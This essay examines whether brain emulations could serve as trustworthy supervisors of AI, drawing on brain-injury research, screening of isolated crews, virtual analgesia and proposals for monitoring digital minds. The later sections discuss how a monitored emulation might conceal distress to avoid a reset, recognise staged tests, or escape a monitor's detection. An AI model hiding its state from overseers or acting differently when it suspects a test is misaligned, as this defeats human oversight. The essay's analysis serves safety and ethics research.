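At many synapses, fast receptors respond to a chemical signal by opening channels in the receiving cell's membrane, and the cell reacts within milliseconds. Slower receptors start reactions inside the cell that can last for hours and change how easily it fires, how it learns, or which genes it uses. An emulation that included the fast receptors but not the slow ones might talk, calculate and recognise faces normally, but never calm down after a fright. Leaving out hormones could do similar damage, since a shortage of thyroid hormone alone can make a person sluggish and depressed.

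Slow processes are also easy to overlook. People who feel sick a few hours after trying a new food often dislike it afterwards. This may be partly because a new taste sets off two chemical changes in the cortex. Both begin within half an hour, and one wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight. Researchers who looked only at how the cells responded to the last few seconds of input would miss these changes. A modeller could miss the slow processes behind mood in the same way.

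*Human Minds are Fragile*, an online post, argues that very small physical changes can transform how a person behaves. Its examples include a dose of LSD and magnetic interference with the amygdala, a region involved in fear and aggression. The post claims that such interference could turn someone into a would-be serial killer. One reader objected that even if many killers have amygdala damage, most people with that damage may never kill anyone. Another agreed that damage to certain networks can have extreme consequences, but said that nobody can predict well how even a familiar brain injury will affect a particular person.

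That makes disaster less certain, but even operators who know that their model leaves out a particular receptor can't work out which symptoms to look for.

A related argument is that natural selection made the human brain robust against the problems our ancestors faced, but a simulated brain could go wrong in ways that no living brain has. Even living brains tolerate only small changes in some respects. Drugs, tumours and lack of sleep can cause psychosis, and a slight imbalance in one or two of the brain's signalling chemicals may too.

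A fault could also make an emulation more likeable. People with Williams syndrome, who lack a small piece of chromosome 7, are extremely sociable, and as children they show little fear of strangers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon attributes some of this to frontal lobes that are normal in size but too large relative to the rest of the brain, which is smaller than usual. If he is right, a modeller who made one region slightly too weak could change the emulation's overall personality. The emulation might charm everyone who tested it but be too trusting to keep a password from a friendly stranger.

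Brains can survive a great deal of damage. A reader of *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* noted that losing 1% of your neurons could be disastrous if the loss destroyed the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, but that you might not notice even larger losses if they were scattered. Modelling errors, however, probably wouldn't be scattered. If modellers gave one type of receptor the wrong strength, the error would affect every cell with that receptor, much as a drug that never wore off would, and no correct receptors of that type would remain to compensate.

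### Faults behind normal answers

In the same dialogue, Sandberg worried that a project could get stuck endlessly adjusting its model's settings. Nervous systems are so flexible that a bad model can fit the recordings very well, which hides the fact that something is missing.

*Human Minds are Fragile* criticized AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for specifying human values. Christiano replied that if small errors make a model behave wrongly, people can quickly rule out the wrong models by comparing them with the real person. This is a fair point about errors that show up in the comparison. But scanning destroys the brain, so operators could compare the emulation only with whatever records the person left, and nobody has records of how they behave after a subjective century or a thousand resets.

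Some people with brain injuries can still pass most ordinary tests. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps to produce social emotions such as guilt and compassion. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143 and their usual mood was normal. A clinician using interviews and relatives' reports rated five of the six as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as moderately or mildly impaired.

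The six patients, 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain answered questions about 50 imaginary situations. The three groups did not differ reliably on 37 of these. For example, the patients were as unwilling as everyone else to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The other 13 were hard cases in which someone could do something terrible for a greater good, such as smothering their baby to save a number of people. On these, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. An examiner who asked only about the other 37 situations would have missed this difference.

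In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave almost the same questions to five British men with damage to the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events. These patients also answered the easier questions normally, but they approved far fewer of the hard sacrifices than healthy British men. The patients explained their answers as gut feelings, and mostly didn't picture the scene or its consequences.

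The healthy groups in the two experiments gave very different answers, even though the experiments look like mirror images. The Iowans with brain damage approved 70.5% of the hard sacrifices, or odds of about 2.4 to 1. Dividing by 4.7 gives odds of about 0.5 to 1 for the healthy Iowans, an approval rate of roughly a third.

| Group | Hard sacrifices approved |
|---|---|
| Healthy people in Iowa | About 34% (worked out from the odds) |
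| Iowans with prefrontal damage | 70.5% |
| Healthy British men | 65% |
| British men with hippocampal damage | 34% |

The injured Iowans answered much like the healthy Britons, and the injured Britons much like the healthy Iowans. The groups were small, so chance may explain some of this. But an operator couldn't diagnose either injury by comparing an emulation's answers with a general norm, and would need the same person's answers from before the scan.

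Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, also object that psychologists attribute one answer to calculation and the other to emotion without testing whether they are right. Someone could choose either answer by mistake, at random, or for some other reason. This objection weakens the theory that prefrontal damage leaves patients relying on calculation rather than emotion, but not the finding that the patients answered differently. Their lack of guilt is also worrying whether or not the theory is correct, because the evidence for it comes from reports of how they behaved at home.

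*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of research on patients with brain damage, reports that people with ventromedial damage also tend to judge an action by its outcome and neglect the intention behind it. An emulation with a similar fault, supervising an AI, might dismiss an attempt at sabotage because it had failed.

### An emulation that can't form new memories

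Brains learn largely by strengthening and weakening synapses, a process called synaptic plasticity. An upload whose makers failed to model this would have the memory loss that davidad warned of. In the comments on the uploading dialogue, participants debated whether such an emulation would be useful. The host suspected that a mathematics champion scanned just before an exam could still do well on it. A reader replied that the champion had done most of the figuring out over months of study, and that a physicist who couldn't build on new knowledge would never write another groundbreaking paper.

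Memory loss would have mixed effects on trust. An emulation that forgot each conversation could hardly hold a grudge, and boredom couldn't build up in it over centuries. But it also couldn't remember its promises or notice when an AI contradicted itself from one conversation to the next. It could keep notes, but much of what it believed would then depend on whoever controlled them.

An emulation without plasticity might also be unhappy. Relatives of McCormick and colleagues' five patients said that the men had become more easily overwhelmed and more dependent, and the patients themselves often described becoming more emotional and more nervous around other people. Their skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal, was higher than that of healthy men even when they read about something as neutral as harvesting turnips. The emulation would still have a hippocampus, so it might be able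 to picture scenes that these men couldn't, but nobody knows which of their symptoms it would share.

### What operators would owe a failed copy

Programmers normally fix faults by running a program, seeing what goes wrong, and throwing the bad version away. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that early scans might produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". It might be wrong to switch them off, and he was unsure whether researchers could store them while making a better version. In an earlier talk that Gizmodo covered, he had raised the similar problem that an emulation might have rights but lead a life not worth living, or be unable to say what it wanted.

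In the same article, Gizmodo quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who compares the first conscious machines to infants that scientists have deliberately engineered, for research, to have mental disabilities. The comparison seems a little unfair to modellers who are trying to avoid faults, though they would know beforehand that some of their early copies would probably be ill.

This duty would slow down a project that is racing competitors, since every failed attempt could become a patient who needs hardware, company and care for perhaps centuries of subjective time. Operators who deleted the failures instead would have to hide this from the version that worked, or explain it. A healthy emulation may well identify with earlier copies of itself that woke up in terror and were deleted.

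### Virtual painkillers

Sandberg (2014) first proposed deliberate relief for emulated animals. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, he suggests judging the treatment of a virtual animal by analogy with the real one. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's tail may be cruel too. Researchers could therefore give the emulated mouse virtual painkillers or leave out its pain system. Sandberg told Ars Technica, in *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, that virtual painkillers might be far better than real ones, because "you literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain".

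Operators who dull the pain of an emulated person in a position of trust would need to know what else they remove with it, because that person, unlike a mouse in a drug trial, has to be loyal. They could stop the simulated body from sending damage signals, which leaves the brain model unchanged, or they could alter the brain model itself. They would have to alter it to relieve grief, loneliness or dread, since these don't start with a signal from the body.

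*Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) tested whether people with congenital insensitivity to pain, who have never felt pain, can recognise it in others. They judged pain from faces about as well as other people did. But when they watched videos of injuries without seeing or hearing how the victim reacted, they tended to rate the pain lower and felt less aversion. Those with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings.

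Brain scans also suggest that these people care about others' pain, though their brains may produce that concern differently. *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, describes an experiment in which watching pain activated the same two brain regions in them as in other people. The Psychologist reports that the most empathetic of them relied more on brain areas involved in taking another person's perspective, perhaps to make up for not knowing how the injury felt.

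So a person can be decent without feeling pain. But people born without it have had a lifetime to find another way to understand it, whereas an emulated adult would lose the ability to feel it suddenly. The gap in their understanding could also matter, because an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would rarely watch a living face. It would learn about most injuries from reports and figures, which, like the videos, leave out the victim's reaction.

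Temporary pain relief is closer to what an emulated adult would experience. In a trial described in *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy*, students took either 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol (acetaminophen) or a placebo, without knowing which, and heard noise blasts of up to 105 decibels. Those who took paracetamol found the noise less unpleasant, thought it would bother other people less, and felt less concern for them. A later experiment, *A Social Analgesic?*, found that paracetamol also reduced people's pleasure at others' good fortune. It used imaginary situations without neutral ones for comparison, and the researchers wanted others to replicate it.

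Studies of other kinds of pain relief disagree. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports the effect its title describes. But in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, a fake painkilling gel made 45 people's right hands less sensitive to pain but did not make them care less about pictures of injured right hands than injured left hands. This may reassure operators who only want to block signals from one part of a simulated body, but it is little evidence about the effects of a drug, which acts on the whole brain.

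Pain itself can also make people less caring. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports that people with chronic pain were less inclined to respond helpfully to others. An emulation in constant pain because of a fault might therefore become kinder once its operators relieved the pain.

### Drugs that change mood

Virtual drugs for despair or anxiety would have to alter the brain model. The nearest human equivalents are antidepressants, many of which raise the activity of serotonin, a chemical that influences mood. Even when such a drug works, it may change a person in other ways.

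In an online discussion about altering the brain, one participant reported that an antidepressant had greatly improved their mood and energy but had also made them more stubborn and drawn them into pointless arguments. They thought they had noticed the stubbornness only because they were unusually introspective. One person's impression proves little, but an emulation on a virtual antidepressant might change in a similar way without realising it, so its operators couldn't rely on its own reports.

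Some people on antidepressants also complain that their feelings have gone flat. Depression can do this too, so the drug may not be the cause. Flatness doesn't necessarily make people treat others worse. Someone who no longer cries at films may still look after their children and turn down bribes.

Koenigs and colleagues' patients had a severe loss of social emotion, but they weren't reliably calm. In an earlier experiment, people with the same kind of brain damage were unusually likely to reject unfair offers of money, which the researchers attributed to poorly controlled anger. If engineers weakened the wrong circuit, they might remove an emulation's guilt but leave it prone to anger.

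### Fidelity or relief

A faithful emulation can suffer, and some of the conditions of its life may make it ill or resentful. Operators could alter it to suffer less, but the original person's good record would then be weaker evidence of how it will behave. Testing the altered mind from scratch would give up the main advantage of copying a known person.

The dilemma is less severe than it sounds, because people can still trust someone who has changed in some ways. They generally keep trusting a colleague who starts taking antidepressants, because they have seen many others take them and have a fair idea of what to expect. An alteration to an emulation is easier to accept if people already have experience with something similar, and if the emulation keeps most of the feelings that made the original person trustworthy.

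Mildly dulling an emulation's distress has a human precedent, since millions of people hold responsible jobs while taking drugs that soften their moods. But to simulate such a drug, modellers would need an accurate model of the serotonin system, and early emulations may leave much of it out. Modellers would probably do something cruder, such as weakening by a fifth whatever activity accompanied distress, and no human has lived with that change. Operators would also be tempted to repeat it, and five such cuts would leave only about a third of the activity's original strength.

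Operators might also dull distress that is justified. Suppose an emulation is angry because its operators lied to it, and they reduce its anger instead of apologising. The emulation may become easier to work with, but it also becomes worse at recognising that a lie is wrong, including when an AI lies to the people the emulation is supposed to protect. A little fear and guilt may be just as useful to someone with a great deal of power.

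Removing only physical pain is safer. Operators can do it in the simulated body, much as a dentist numbs a jaw, and leave the person's brain model intact. They could also restore the signals if the emulation became careless or cold. Numbing the body wouldn't stop every pain, because the brain can produce pain without signals from the body, as it does in phantom limbs. There is also no obvious part of the brain to turn off to stop pain. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes someone who still found pain unpleasant after losing much of three brain regions that scientists had linked to the suffering in pain.

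Even perfect pain relief would not relieve most of an emulation's likely troubles. It may be lonely, bored, afraid of deletion or angry at its operators without being in physical pain. Painkillers are worth giving for the emulation's own sake, and they would prevent some breakdowns, but they don't resolve the dilemma.

Choosing someone who is calm by nature comes closer to resolving it, because operators wouldn't have to alter anything. Friends and colleagues have already seen that person be both calm and well behaved. The operators could even scan someone born unable to feel pain. But calm can come from coping well with strong feelings or from not having them, and the difference is easy to miss. The most intelligent of Koenigs and colleagues' six patients had an IQ of 143 and scored zero on a depression questionnaire. An operator looking for a clever, consistently cheerful person might have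 picked that patient first, and would have got someone with severely impaired empathy and guilt.

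## Choosing, housing and monitoring emulations so that they stay stable

The best reply to the fragility argument is that operators can avoid most of the conditions that would harm an emulation. They can scan a steady person, give the emulation a good simulated body, company and rest, and intervene at the first sign of trouble. Navies and space agencies already try to do much the same for isolated crews, though some crew members still break down.

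### Screening people before the scan

According to *Psychological Screening for Exceptional Environments*, psychologists who screen people for hard postings aim to "select out" anyone with a mental disorder or another known risk factor and "select in" people whose traits predict good performance.

The US Navy gave prospective submariners a questionnaire called SUBSCREEN from 1987 to 2020. In April 2022 it introduced a successor covering personality, behaviour and attitudes, as Swedlund (2025) reports in *SUBFOR to Expand Administration of NSMRL's SUBFIT Assessment*. It later decided to give the new questionnaire to all enlisted submariners, partly because too many were leaving early.

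It is hard to tell how much screening protects these crews. *Submarine medicine as an analog for spaceflight* describes one study that found more mental illness on submarines than on surface ships, and another that found fewer psychiatric hospital admissions. Screening may explain the lower admissions, but so may a greater reluctance to evacuate people from submarines. Screened crews do still have breakdowns. *Reduced physical activity during submarine deployment* cites a study of 1,283 medical evacuations of US submariners between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 24.3% were psychiatric, or about 35 a year, and nearly half of the psychiatric evacuations involved thoughts of suicide.

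*Predictors of Behavior and Performance in Extreme Environments* (Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues) compared the screening results of 657 American men with how well they got through an Antarctic winter. The men's backgrounds, personalities and stations together explained only 9–17% of the variation in their performance. Less neurotic men did better, but so did men who were less extraverted, less conscientious and less eager for affection. Someone who copes well with an Antarctic winter may therefore not be conscientious enough to guard a power grid.

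Interviews may miss useful information. In *Psychological selection of Antarctic personnel*, Grant, Eriksen and colleagues (2007) gave nine psychological tests to 348 applicants to the British Antarctic Survey but did not show the selection panel the scores. The panel's choices did not significantly agree with the scores. Yet people whom station commanders later rated as poor were much more likely to have scored high on defensive hostility. Women also did better than men in the Antarctic, although the panel was less likely to choose them.

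There is less public evidence about astronauts. *Psychological Predictors of Astronaut Effectiveness* (Rose, 1994) found that five personality scales were related to the effectiveness of 65 NASA astronauts. But the US National Academies have complained that NASA restricted access to psychological test results, which left mostly anecdotes about how personality affects astronauts' performance. *Risk of Adverse Cognitive or Behavioral Changes and Psychiatric Disorders*, a NASA review, says that even excellent selection cannot rule out behavioural problems serious enough to threaten a mission.

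### The arithmetic of a good test

Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for scanning, and 20 of them would break down as emulations. Suppose also that a test identifies 80% of the people who would break down (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who would stay well (its specificity).

| | Would break down | Would stay well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators reject | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Operators accept | 4 | 882 | 886 |
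| All volunteers | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 886 people who pass, four (0.45%) would still break down, compared with 2% of all the volunteers. The operators reject 98 sound people to avoid 16 unsound ones. A navy short of sailors might find that wasteful, but an emulation project needs only a few people, so it can reject many sound volunteers. A second test with the same accuracy would reduce the risk to about 0.1% if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. In practice they probably wouldn't be, because someone who can hide their troubles from one questionnaire can probably hide them from another.

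A real questionnaire can come close to this accuracy, but on an easier task. Van Wijk and Muller (2026), in *Psychometric validity and clinical utility of the GHQ-12 for screening psychological health*, studied 730 South Africans in isolated, confined or otherwise unusual jobs. Psychologists who had not seen the scores interviewed everyone on the same day and diagnosed 16 people with major depression. At the best cut-off, the questionnaire flagged 13 of the 16 (81.3% sensitivity), along with about 118 people without that diagnosis (83.5% specificity).

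But those 16 people were already ill. Operators would need to predict which healthy people will fall ill later, in conditions nobody has experienced. *Association between baseline psychological attributes and mental health outcomes after soldiers returned* compared soldiers' early psychological scores with their mental health after combat, a task closer to this one. It warns that using the same test to make employment decisions would be a mistake.

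### Why a human test may fail for emulations

The meaning of a test score depends on the setting. In *Personality Characteristics of Successful Navy Submarine Personnel*, Johnson, Lall and Moes (1996) tested 100 senior submariners who were good at their jobs, and 37 met the test's criteria for a personality disorder. Their typical traits included detachment and workaholism, which may be useful on a submarine. Conversely, a trait that is harmless in a biological person could cause trouble in an emulation. Somebody who has always dealt with stress by going for a long run might seem unusually calm, but lose that calm as an emulation without a body to exercise.

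Similar doubts arise about astronauts. *Human behavior and performance in deep space exploration* points out that space agencies designed their selection methods for low Earth orbit and need evidence that these will work for longer missions. *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* notes that researchers conventionally need about 200 people to check a questionnaire properly in a new setting. The International Space Station has had only a few hundred long-term residents, and the first emulation project might have only one emulation.

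If emulated life is much harder than life on a submarine, even an accurate test would offer much less protection. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 volunteers would break down, rather than 20. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 690 people would pass, and 60 of them (8.7%) would break down. If the test also measured the wrong things, so that its sensitivity fell to 40%, 810 people would pass and 180 of them (22%) would break down.

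A screening mistake also matters more when the person is a template, because every copy has the same weakness. If a space agency wrongly passes one astronaut, the rest of the crew can take over that person's work. In the original example, an operator who ran 10,000 different people who had passed the test would expect 45 of them to break down. If the operator instead ran 10,000 copies of one such person in the same conditions, there would be a 0.45% chance that they would all break down, and otherwise none would.

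Operators could repeat the tests after the scan. If the emulation's answers differed sharply from the original person's, the model might be faulty. But a faithful emulation would give the same answers as the original, so repeating the tests would not show how it will cope with the life ahead of it.

### What good living conditions would cost

Employers of isolated crews regulate living and working conditions as well as selecting who serves. NASA (2023) sets standards for its crews' workload, privacy and sleeping quarters, including noise limits for the quarters. An emulation's operators could go much further, because they control nearly everything it experiences.

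| Measure | Harm it would reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A good simulated body | Sensory deprivation, a feeling of suffocation, a sense of unreality | Money for modelling and hardware |
| Companions at the same speed | Loneliness | Speed, if they share hardware, and some security, since they could plot together |
| Limited runs | Boredom, rigidity, gradual change of character | Lost experience, and money to support retired emulations |
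| Rest | Exhaustion | Working time |
| A known end date | The hopelessness of open-ended confinement | Security, if the emulation must be let out on that date |
| Consent | The grievance of being forced | Fewer candidates, and openness about the operators' plans |

We can use Salamon's four thousand years of research to estimate roughly how much this would slow the work. The operators in that plan have a four-year lead and could use all their hardware to run one emulation at 1,000 times human speed. Suppose they instead run a team of ten, use half the hardware for bodies and surroundings, and have everyone work 12 hours a day. Each emulation then runs at 50 times human speed. In four years it lives through 200 years and works for half of them, so the team does a thousand years of work.

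That is a quarter of the original figure, so the operators would need about four times as much hardware to make up the difference. A rich company or a government might well manage this, but it would be harder for an operator whose lead was shrinking. The extra hardware also would not let ten people do a long chain of reasoning as quickly as one very fast person.

Limiting how long each emulation works would add to the project's costs. If each emulation retired after 20 subjective years, the project would need ten teams in succession. When the last team started work, there would be 90 retired emulations, and running them at human speed in equally good surroundings would take about 18% as much hardware as running the working team. Operators could avoid that expense by deleting the retired emulations, but then every worker would spend its career expecting deletion.

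Company at work may not be enough to keep an emulation stable. In van Wijk and Muller's study, people who felt close to their immediate family scored about 4.5 points lower on a 36-point distress scale than people who did not. This may be because closeness protects people from distress or because distress damages family relationships. Keeping an emulation close to living relatives would mean slowing it down further and, if it was sealed off, making it somewhat less secure.

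The operators could promise an emulation an end date without opening the system on that date. After one subjective year, the emulation could choose to stop work, retire inside the sealed system or sign up for another year. This would weaken security only slightly, though an important worker might leave at a bad moment. It would also make consent more meaningful, because the emulation could decide again once it knew what the life was like. Bradley and Saad note that somebody who agrees at one stage may not agree later, especially if their mind has changed a great deal.

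These promises would reassure an emulation only if it believed them, and its operators could break them without its knowledge. An outside inspector with access to the hardware would help. There is also no proven method for keeping humans stable in long isolation that operators could copy. NASA has not yet developed and validated workable ways to protect behavioural health on exploration missions, such as a flight to Mars.

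### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Saad and Bradley, the philosophers who invented Emma, have also proposed a method called Access, Monitor, Prevent for preventing suffering in digital minds. It begins with a rule that developers may create an advanced digital mind only if people can tell what its experiences are like. Behaviour is not a reliable enough guide, and there is no settled theory of consciousness to use instead, so Saad and Bradley propose a test of what they call functional connectedness.

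A digital mind passes if it would be physically possible to turn it into a normally functioning human by replacing its parts in stages, each no more than 10% of the whole, without ever changing how it works. Nobody has to actually carry out the replacement.

The test relies on Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument, a companion to the one about replacing a person's neurons bit by bit. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Suppose surgeons gradually replaced your neurons with chips while you looked at a red apple, and the finished silicon brain would see the apple as green. At some stage, a replacement must have greatly changed the colour you experience. If the surgeons installed a switch at that stage and flipped between the neurons and the chips, the apple would seem to flash red and green. But you would go on saying that nothing unusual was happening, because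 the chips do exactly what the neurons did.

Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person could miss such an obvious change, so they conclude that the silicon brain's experiences, if it has any, cannot be very different from yours. Their argument isn't a proof, because the chips guarantee that you could never report the change. It depends on how absurd it seems that you could fail to notice the apple flashing. If that does seem absurd, then by the same reasoning, an emulation whose brain states matched those of a calm person would not be in agony.

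Once a mind has passed the test, its operators monitor it for the signs that accompany suffering in humans, including signs in its speech, behaviour and simulated brain activity. They then keep it from suffering, for example by shielding it from painful stimuli or changing how it processes them. However, they may not simply remove a "pain centre", because the altered mind would no longer work like a normal human's.

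The proposal suits emulations because their makers try to reproduce the workings of a human brain. Other advanced AI systems lack this resemblance, and nearly all of them would fail the test. Saad and Bradley regard this as a moral reason to prefer brain emulation. The resemblance also helps in judging trustworthiness, because doctors who know the signs of human despair could look for them in an emulation.

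Saad and Bradley admit several limits. Few developers may accept a rule that forbids most kinds of advanced AI. It would also be hard to show that a mind passes the test, because checking would require building intermediate minds that the rule might forbid. The argument rules out only large differences in experience. Some minds may be impossible to use without causing them at least a little suffering, but permitting a little could lead people to permit a lot. Saad and Bradley leave the question of how to respect a digital mind's autonomy for later work.

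The third step could be a problem for an emulation in a responsible job. An emulation that runs a city's water supply has to hear about poisonings, and a poisoning would distress any decent person. If operators shield it from all distress, they must withhold some bad news or dull its reaction, which brings back the difficulties of altering the brain model. They would do better to allow ordinary, short-lived distress and try to prevent only the kind that leads to breakdown.

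### Monitoring a mind that may hide its distress

Astronauts on the International Space Station have a private conversation with a psychological clinician every week. *Psychological monitoring in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* notes that such scheduled checks can miss problems that begin and end between appointments. For an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, even weekly appointments, by its own clock, would fall every ten minutes of real time. The review recommends extra checks after events such as an equipment failure or bad news from home, and continuous records of sleep and heart rate. An emulation's operators could also record the whole brain model.

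Operators would still have to decide when to act. Van Wijk and Muller suggest using two thresholds. In their study, they recommended closer monitoring for depression above a score of 7 and urgent attention above 11. The lower threshold was meant to catch 95% of cases, and the upper one to flag only 5% of people without depression. They caution that few people in the study were ill. But the approach seems sensible for emulations, because operators could respond to the first warning with a conversation or a holiday instead of a reset.

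They should also compare each emulation with its own past. Van Wijk and Muller followed 48 people on two three-week sea patrols, the second of which involved severe weather and mechanical trouble. The group's average distress hardly changed, but four people's scores rose by at least eight points.

If an emulation expects a reset whenever it admits to despair, it has good reason to say it is fine. Access to its brain model would make its lies easier to catch than a human's, but perhaps not easy enough. Researchers would have learned the signs of despair mainly from people who were willing to describe it, and an emulation with centuries of practice at controlling itself might show those signs differently. A monitor built to detect suffering could also miss a calm, well-considered grievance, which might not involve any suffering.

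The operators could also make the problem worse. If they adjust an emulation until the monitor stops detecting distress, they may have cured the distress or produced a form of it that the monitor can't detect.

The emulation might resent the monitoring as well. Emma's operators usually watch her thoughts without telling her, because they want to know how she behaves when she thinks she is alone. Bradley and Saad compare this to life under an extreme totalitarian regime. Open monitoring would be less insulting, but the emulation would then know what to hide.

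One compromise is to let a doctor independent of the operators see the full record and pass on only warnings of danger. The emulation might then speak more freely, as astronauts may in their private conferences. But the doctor might come to sympathise with an emulation that had good reason to be angry with the operators, and choose not to report its anger.

### Trial runs that cause the harm they look for

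The main problem with screening is that operators have to guess from a questionnaire how a person would react to emulated life. Salamon's idea of repeatedly testing an emulation from the same saved state could solve this. Operators could put one copy through a hard year, then start again with a copy that remembered none of it.

The method could produce a lot of evidence quickly. If 300 subjective years of trials produced no breakdowns, the operators could be 95% confident that the risk was below about 1% per subjective year in similar conditions. Running in parallel at 1,000 times human speed, 300 copies could complete the trials in under nine hours. Each trial would need a different situation, as in any test of identical copies.

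But a trial can reveal a breaking point only if at least one copy breaks down. If the true risk were 5% per subjective year, about 15 of the 300 copies would break down before the operators learned the risk. They would need more trials to learn whether loneliness or overwork was the cause, and still more to find a treatment that worked. Restarting from the saved state would spare the next copy the memory, but the copy that broke down would already have suffered as much as a hospital patient would.

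Milder trials would do less harm. The operators could start with the conditions they intend to provide, lengthen each run gradually, and stop at the first warning sign. The men in the Mars-500 isolation experiment differed early on and stayed different, so early signs may be informative. But this approach would provide little evidence about how emulations handle emergencies, and an emulation that was content after one subjective year might not be content after ten.

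Trials could also affect how an emulation does its real job. Bradley and Saad describe how operators might keep an emulation unsure whether it was still in a test, so that it would never feel safe betraying them. But an emulation that had discovered many staged disasters would have good reason to doubt the next one. If it suspected that a report of poisoned water was only an exercise, it might respond slowly or try something reckless.

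### Safety against decent treatment

Many of these measures conflict with one another. Informed consent requires operators to be honest about what they will do, but realistic trials require them to deceive. Secret monitoring invades an emulation's privacy, and a security team may want to keep the emulation confined well past any promised date. Bradley and Saad argue that this is a general problem with alignment, because the usual methods would seriously wrong any mind whose interests matter. They think even a 1% chance that an emulation has interests like a person's would be enough to require a justification for using them.

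Bradley and Saad consider several solutions, one of which is that the operators might make up for Emma's suffering by giving her a great deal of pleasure. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's reply that you can't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that you once supported her pay rise. Giving pleasure to a later copy would also do nothing for an earlier copy that the operators had deleted.

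The operators might say instead that a less scrupulous company would treat emulations even worse if it developed them first. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasons this way, together they will create the race each fears. They admit that the ethics of such races is difficult. Pointing to a less scrupulous rival is probably the excuse that real operators would find most tempting.

A third possibility is to create a mind that welcomes its treatment. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagined Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to take great joy in diving into the sun to collect data. But Emma's operators don't know how to give her such values from the start, and they would have to wrong her while shaping her values. Bradley and Saad also worry that a mind made this way might lack self-respect or never get the chance to reconsider what it wants.

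They do not claim that aligning an emulation decently is impossible. Their story may also overstate the problem for a copy of a carefully chosen adult. Emma's engineers have to spend millions of subjective years giving her a coherent character, whereas a copy of a real person would already have one that friends and colleagues had known for decades. Its operators would therefore have much less reason to brainwash it or destroy one failed version after another.

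The operators would still want to confine the emulation, monitor it and test it under false pretences. They could be open about the confinement and monitoring and set limits on both. Military survival training offers a partial model for the deceptive tests, since trainees can know that a mock enemy will capture and interrogate them without knowing exactly what will happen. A person could likewise agree before the scan to a fixed number of staged hardships, each with a time limit, and to a full explanation afterwards. The operators would have to keep every tested copy running, or at least stored, if it wanted to go on living.

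An emulation that had agreed to be tested with staged betrayals would suspect a test whenever its operators seemed to betray it. If it stayed calm, that might be only because it had recognised the test, so operators who kept to the agreement would never know for certain how it would react to a real betrayal.
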